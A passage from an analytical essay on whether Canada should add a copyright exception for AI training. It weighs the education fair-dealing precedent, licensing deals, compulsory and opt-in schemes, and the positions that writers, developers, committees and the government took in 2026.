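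Estimates of the amount of copying vary widely. Degen said that institutions copied over 600 million pages a year for course packs alone, while Access Copyright's chief executive gave the same number for all the copying that educational institutions had stopped paying for. Publishers Weekly's *Canadian Educators Sue Copyright Organization* reports an Access Copyright estimate of 150 million pages. Some of the difference may be due to which pages each estimate included.

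Writers also have a grievance that doesn't depend on these numbers. Degen quoted assurances from 2011 that the education sector "pays for licences and copyright, and will continue to do so". Parliament added the new purpose after hearing this, and most of the sector then stopped paying Access Copyright. Lawmakers have some reason to be wary when technology companies promise that an exception would leave licensing intact.

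### The two committee reports of 2019

Two House of Commons committees heard much of this evidence and came to different conclusions. In May 2019 the heritage committee recommended that fair dealing should not apply to educational institutions when a work is commercially available, which was close to what Access Copyright had proposed. It also wanted the government to promote a return to collective licensing. The industry committee, which was conducting the official review of the Act, reported in June and did not recommend cutting back educational fair dealing. It suggested that the government help the two sides reach a consensus, and that MPs revisit the question within three years with better evidence.

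The industry committee also recommended the amendment for informational analysis that Carys Craig now wants Parliament to adopt. Its members had heard Degen's account of education and still proposed a new exception for mining. Parliament has acted on neither report's advice about education. The government promised fair remuneration for creators in educational publishing in its 2022 budget, but Access Copyright described that commitment as unfulfilled in its 2023 annual report.

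### How well the precedent fits AI training

Schools and AI developers both copy on a large scale while the limits of fair dealing are uncertain, and in both cases authors depend on a collective that cannot make anyone take a licence. In *Like Wasps at a Picnic*, Stephens makes the same point about incentives as the union. The experience in education partly supports him, since institutions that believed they could lawfully copy excerpts mostly stopped paying Access Copyright for permission.

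Some of the differences make Degen's case stronger than the education precedent. A commercial developer cannot say, as York could, that its savings go to teaching students. It also copies whole books, while the guidelines cover excerpts and so leave schools a reason to buy textbooks. Parliament could also write a mining exception without the fairness test that educational copying must still pass, which would give developers even less reason to pay than universities have.

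Other differences also weaken Degen's comparison. Students read the photocopied chapter, which may replace something they or their school would have bought, but nobody reads the copy in a training dataset. Access Copyright also had an established licence and decades of revenue, so its losses are measurable. In 2023 the union said that AI developers were showing no initiative to license books, so an exception would mostly have prevented future income, and the education figures cannot show how much that would be. The union also blames the vagueness of "education" for years of litigation, but that is a reason to draft an exception precisely, not necessarily to reject one.

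The timing is a more serious problem. York stopped paying before the amendment, and the schools left after a judgment that had already brought their copying under research and private study. The amendment probably encouraged them. Denise Amyot, who led the colleges' association, told the industry committee that the amendment and the Supreme Court's ruling had together changed the copyright landscape. But if the courts were the main cause, keeping a mining exception out of the Act will not protect authors, because a court could still find that training is fair dealing for research. The education example therefore supports narrowing fair dealing more than it supports leaving the Act alone, which is what Degen asked the Senate to do in 2026. In 2018 he had called for narrowing, when he wanted Parliament to remove education from the list of purposes and require collective licensing.

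## Licensing in place of an exception

Schools and universities had paid for copying licences for decades before they stopped, but the market for AI training rights has barely begun. Degen told the Senate's transport and communications committee in April 2026 that writers are "at the dawn of a new licensing market", based on voluntary individual or collective licences, and he cautioned the government not to destroy it. Whether an exception would destroy this market depends on what developers are paying for when they buy a licence.

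### What the union asks for

On its page about AI, the Writers' Union of Canada adopts the demands of an open letter from the US Authors Guild. The union wants developers to get permission to use copyrighted work, pay for past and continuing use, and pay again when works are used in AI output. The demand for payment on output goes further than copyright. A model trained on a thousand thrillers may produce a new one that copies none of them. The new thriller wouldn't infringe copyright, so authors could get that payment only by negotiating it.

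The union has also added wording to its model book contract that reserves the author's right to refuse AI training. Many older contracts don't mention training, and a publisher may believe it already holds the right to license a book for that purpose.

Authors also need to know which books a developer has used, since they can't charge for copying they don't know about. Some of the union's opponents also support disclosure. In *Creativity & Copyright in the World of Gen-AI*, the technology-law clinic CIPPIC's submission to the federal consultation, Kearney and Spanglett (2024) argue that mining doesn't infringe copyright, but that developers should still have to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Geist (2026), in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, calls for a transparency statute that covers the works in training data.

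Degen asked the senators for a list of books, and he also wants companies to explain how their models function. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries* (2026) reports that Alexandra Kearney, a games developer, doubted that models could offer such an explanation without performing worse. Her doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't justify withholding the list, which is all an author needs to send an invoice.

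### Why a developer would stop paying

Suppose a Toronto developer wants to train a model on a history of the fur trade that sells as an e-book for $20. Its lawyers see a 30 per cent chance that the author will sue and win if it copies the book without a licence, and they expect an award of $5,000. Copying therefore has an expected cost of $1,500, and the developer should accept any licence fee below that, provided the book is worth the fee as training data. If Parliament passes an exception, that risk disappears. The developer then buys the e-book, which earns the author a few dollars in royalties, and has no reason to negotiate a licence.

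This is the simplest form of the union's fourth premise, and it is correct, though limited. A court ruling that training is fair dealing would have the same effect.

However, a licence can provide more than permission. Kearney and Spanglett point out that AI companies already sign licences, and they attribute the price to the quality of the material and the wish to avoid litigation, not to an existing duty under copyright law. A newspaper can sell a well-organized archive and future articles, and it can try to block companies that don't pay. A novelist whose book is widely available has little to sell except permission, so an exception would hurt authors of published books more than news organizations.

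The union's prediction fits best where owners cannot withdraw their works from the exception. European owners can withdraw theirs from the European Union's general exception, so they can still sell licences. That exception was already in force when the German publisher Axel Springer licensed its journalism to OpenAI in December 2023.

A Canadian exception would change little for a company that copies and trains in the United States, because after the Federal Court's decision in *Clare v. Meta*, the Canadian Act may not apply to copying done there. Developers that train in Canada, such as Cohere, have the most to gain from an exception. American firms will probably decide whether to buy licences based mainly on American law.

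### What the deals pay and who gets the money

The most relevant offer for book authors comes from HarperCollins, which asked selected non-fiction authors to let Microsoft train on their books. The terms, which became public in November 2024, were US$5,000 a title for three years, split equally between author and publisher. The union was studying the proposal in 2025, according to Hugh Stephens Blog's *We need more Canada in the Training Data, but through Licensing*.

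An author's half is about C$3,500 over three years, or roughly $1,170 a year. The annual amount is more than twice what the average respondent to the union's 2018 survey earned from Access Copyright, and about an eighth of average writing income at the time. The three-year total is close to the US$3,000 a book in Anthropic's piracy settlement. But a writer gets the money only if the publisher puts the book forward, and the licence may not be renewed after three years.

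News and music companies have made much larger deals. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than US$250 million over five years. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage noted that the three major record companies licensed their catalogues to Klay, an AI music start-up, in November 2025. Patrick Rogers, who heads the record companies' association, Music Canada, told senators that lawsuits had helped establish AI as a copyright issue. He said his members were "negotiating with the robbers while they are in the bank vault" and would lose their bargaining advantage if the law let the robbers leave by paying a fine. These deals show that large companies with large catalogues can sell training rights, but few novelists are in that position.

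Collective licensing is the usual answer for everyone else. Erin Finlay of Access Copyright told the heritage committee that collective models for AI were emerging in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom. A licence shows that authors' representatives are willing to sell, but not that developers will pay enough to matter. Suppose a collective licensed 100,000 Canadian books to one developer for $10 million a year and kept 15 per cent for its costs. If publishers took half of the rest, authors would receive $42.50 a year for each title. Ten such licences would bring them a useful amount, but there may not be ten developers willing to pay that much for Canadian books.

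Some witnesses doubted that licensing would support artists. Jonathan Roberge, a Quebec researcher, told the heritage committee that licensed music streaming had not given artists a living. Wyatt Tessari-L'Allié said that AI relies less and less on human content, so the need to scrape it may be temporary. If he is right, authors have a few years to sell licences, and they would lose much of the market during a long delay in Ottawa, even without an exception.

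Many authors may also prefer not to license their work. Degen told the senators that more than 95 per cent of authors in book publishing want nothing to do with AI in creating their work. That figure concerns writing with AI rather than licensing work for AI training, but some of these authors would presumably refuse both. A voluntary system has to let them refuse, even if that makes the market smaller.

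### Can anyone license at this scale?

Kearney and Spanglett describe TDM licensing as it stood in January 2024. Large publishers each set different terms of use for their websites, and small creators usually have none. Anyone who wants to mine many sources has to check the terms of each, may have to pay several owners, and can't be sure that the law requires a licence at all.

Anthropic's special envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, put the objection more strongly, telling an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that licensing every piece of content needed for training there was "technically impossible". Trellis Data, an Australian start-up, argued that Australia could build competitive models without weakening copyright. In a short post, *Technically impossible*, the Sydney consultant Neely (2026) suggests that both may be right, because a general-purpose model needs far more material than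 a narrower commercial one.

Margaret McGuffin of Music Publishers Canada told the Senate committee that her industry had heard the same complaints in the days of Napster, the file-sharing service, and had since negotiated different deals with TikTok, YouTube and Spotify. Books are also relatively easy to license, because a published book has a named author and a publisher, and collectives already keep records of who should be paid. Anonymous forum posts have none of this, but the union's rule that nobody may mine a protected work without the owner's specific agreement also covers them. If developers can license books but not forum posts, the rule would work for the union's members but make it impossible to train a general-purpose model legally in Canada, unless fair dealing covered the unlicensed works.

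### Would licensing favour the richest firms?

CIPPIC's writers say the present system suits large companies, but for different reasons. Kearney and Spanglett worry that the cost of licences will shut out smaller innovators. CIPPIC's *Fair Use and AI*, a student opinion that does not necessarily reflect the clinic's policy, attributes the advantage to legal uncertainty, because big firms can afford to risk a lawsuit and start-ups can't. The student also argues that limited training data makes biased results more likely, and concludes that Canada needs an exception covering both commercial and research mining.

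Uncertainty is a good reason for a clear rule, but that rule could be a requirement to buy licences. The cost objection is harder to answer. Marie-Julie Desrochers of the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions told the senators that AI systems have already used virtually all available content. If so, a new Canadian company would have to pay for material that its established competitors used without paying. The union demands payment for past use, which would reduce this advantage, but only if Canadian authors could enforce it against companies that copied their work abroad.

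Licence fees could also depend on a developer's revenue, so a start-up would pay little until it had customers. Copyright owners would have to agree to this, and a small company has less to offer them than Microsoft does.

### Geist's argument and the reply

In *We Need More Canada in the Training Data*, his statement to the heritage committee, Geist (2025) argues that higher costs would hurt the culture they are meant to protect. He says that if Canada makes it harder or more expensive to develop language models, the work will move elsewhere and developers will leave Canadian material out. Chatbots' answers would then include less about Canada. He wants effective fair dealing rules, "appropriate exceptions", and public AI systems that encourage the use of Canadian content.

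Geist draws a comparison with news on social media, where he says substitutes have replaced conventional sources. Meta removed news from its Canadian platforms in 2023 rather than pay publishers under the Online News Act, but Google agreed to pay $100 million a year under the same law. The Canadian experience therefore supports both Geist's fear that companies will drop content rather than pay for it and his opponents' hope that they will pay.

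Hugh Stephens's reply is advocacy on behalf of rights holders. He agrees that models need more Canadian material but says developers should get it through "licensing not loopholes". He argues that existing deals show companies will pay for reliable, curated content, but that they "will never pay for it" once a statute lets them have it free. He also says Geist misrepresents creators as wanting a new law to mandate payment, when they only want Parliament to leave the existing law alone.

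Stephens is persuasive about incentives but less so about Canadian books. Deals for curated non-fiction don't show that anyone would pay for a first novel from Saskatchewan, and a developer could leave that novel out without making its model noticeably worse. Geist is probably right that developers would leave out some Canadian writing. They are much less likely to leave out Canada altogether, since their Canadian customers would notice.

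When a senator put Geist's concern to the coalition, Desrochers asked whether minority groups whose work is missing from AI systems were "really in a hurry to be there for free". Writers who want readers more than fees may say yes. An opt-in system lets those writers offer their books for free and lets others refuse, which they could not do under an exception without an opt-out.

### Are lost licence fees a loss?

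The union counts the fees that authors would not receive under an exception as harm. Kearney and Spanglett reply that if mining is not infringement, nobody owes payment for it. The union's argument assumes that authors have a right to charge the fees, which is the point in dispute. By the same reasoning, a novelist could claim a loss whenever a critic quoted a paragraph without buying a licence.

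The objection rules out using the fees to prove that training infringes. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 2004, when it held that the availability of a licence is irrelevant to fairness. The objection has less force in Parliament, which can decide who should have the right. MPs may reasonably ask how much money each rule would give to authors and developers, and whether authors would write less without that money. Adding up unpaid fees can't answer these questions, because MPs would need to know what developers would have paid, which is unknown for most books.

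### Five possible rules

| Rule | May a commercial developer train without asking? | Does the author get paid? | Does the union's position allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exception | Yes | Only for the sale of a copy, if there is one | No |
| Research-only exception | No | Not for research | Doubtful |
| Opt-out | Yes, unless the owner has objected | Only if the owner objects and then sells a licence | No |
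| Opt-in | No | Yes, if the two sides agree on a price | Yes |
| Compulsory licence | Yes, at a rate set by law or a tribunal | Yes | No |

Geist told the heritage committee that a properly designed opt-out would offer creators "genuine choice". Most witnesses disagreed. Copyright owners usually opt out through a machine-readable file on a website, but authors don't control most of the sites where their work appears. A novel on a pirate site, for example, carries no opt-out. Arezki Raab of Copibec, Quebec's copying collective, said that scraping software regularly ignores such files. Opting out also brings no payment for earlier use.

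A compulsory licence would solve more of the practical problems, because developers would not have to find every owner and nobody could hold out for an extreme price. Kearney and Spanglett prefer this kind of remuneration to exclusive rights if mining turns out to infringe, because it would keep the market open to newcomers. They warn, though, that publishers could claim the entire value unless the scheme protected authors. Rogers told senators that compulsory rates lead to lower prices and take away an owner's power to withhold work.

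A compulsory licence might be better than the union's system for a writer who mainly wants money, since it would pay for obscure books that no developer would bother to negotiate over. But it would be useless to a writer who wants to refuse permission. Degen asked for authorization as well as remuneration, so his position rules out a compulsory licence even if most of the union's members would earn more from it.

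### The British model and the union's inconsistency

The union's position on research is less clear. In 2023 it opposed any new exception for mining, yet it praised the British approach as workable. The United Kingdom has had an exception for non-commercial research since 2014, so to copy the British model, Canada would have to add an exception or decide that fair dealing already covers such research.

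The union may have been thinking of Britain's decision in February 2023 to withdraw a plan to allow mining for any purpose, after the creative industries objected. On that reading, the union was praising a country that still required a licence for commercial mining. Degen's Senate testimony fits this reading, since he spoke of the permission that "industrial users" need. When he spoke against an exception, he also added the word "ill-conceived", which is not in the text he and Desrochers had prepared, though he probably meant it only as emphasis. Still, the union would lose little by accepting a research-only exception, because an academic who mines novels very probably has a fair dealing defence already.

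Britain later considered a wider exception again, this time with an opt-out, and again retreated. In March 2026 its government said this was no longer its preferred option, but did not rule it out. Australia went further and rejected an exception in October 2025. Degen's allies cite Australia as the example to follow, although the debate there has continued, including at the inquiry where Bleich testified a year later.

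### Ottawa's undecided position

Canada's government has said much less. Its February 2025 report on the consultation recorded the disagreement without choosing a side. According to The Canadian Press' *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright* (2026), Google had argued that existing law already permits training but that the government should make this explicit. Cohere also wanted the law to state that training does not infringe copyright.

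The heritage committee sided with authors in April 2026, after hearing 43 witnesses. It recommended mandatory disclosure of training sources and "a clear opt-in consent requirement" for training on copyrighted works. Desrochers was uneasy about the wording and told senators that asking for a new consent mechanism suggests Canada doesn't already have one. She had a point, because a developer could cite the new requirement as evidence that the old law didn't require consent. Rogers read the recommendation more generously, as MPs' way of saying that AI is a copyright issue.

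The national AI strategy released in June included $2.3 billion in new and expanded funding but did not mention copyright, although the minister responsible for AI had promised the previous summer to address it, Global News reported. Desrochers told The Canadian Press that a clear statement against an exception would open the way for a licensing market. This is plausible, because developers have good reason to delay signing licences if they expect Parliament to make copying free. Paul Deegan of News Media Canada, which represents news publishers, suggested that the government also require its suppliers to pledge not to use content without permission. That could influence companies that train their models abroad, which may be beyond the reach of the Copyright Act.

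The union launched its petition to Parliament on 21 September, seeking transparency and effective regulation so that creators know when developers have used their work and can license it. In just over 24 hours, the petition had enough signatures to require a government response. Degen said that governments are "inundated with lobbying from a tech sector" that has shown it will take what it wants, and that the union was working to keep artists' voices from being drowned out. Both sides are lobbying, and the amount of lobbying is not evidence of who is right. Degen's remark is better understood as explaining why the union wants a public commitment rather than private assurances.

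On 19 November the government named twelve members to a new council on AI and culture, which will advise it on carrying out the national strategy. Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026) lists McGuffin and a representative of Quebec's French-language book publishers, but nobody from the Writers' Union. By early December the government had neither proposed an exception nor formally ruled one out.
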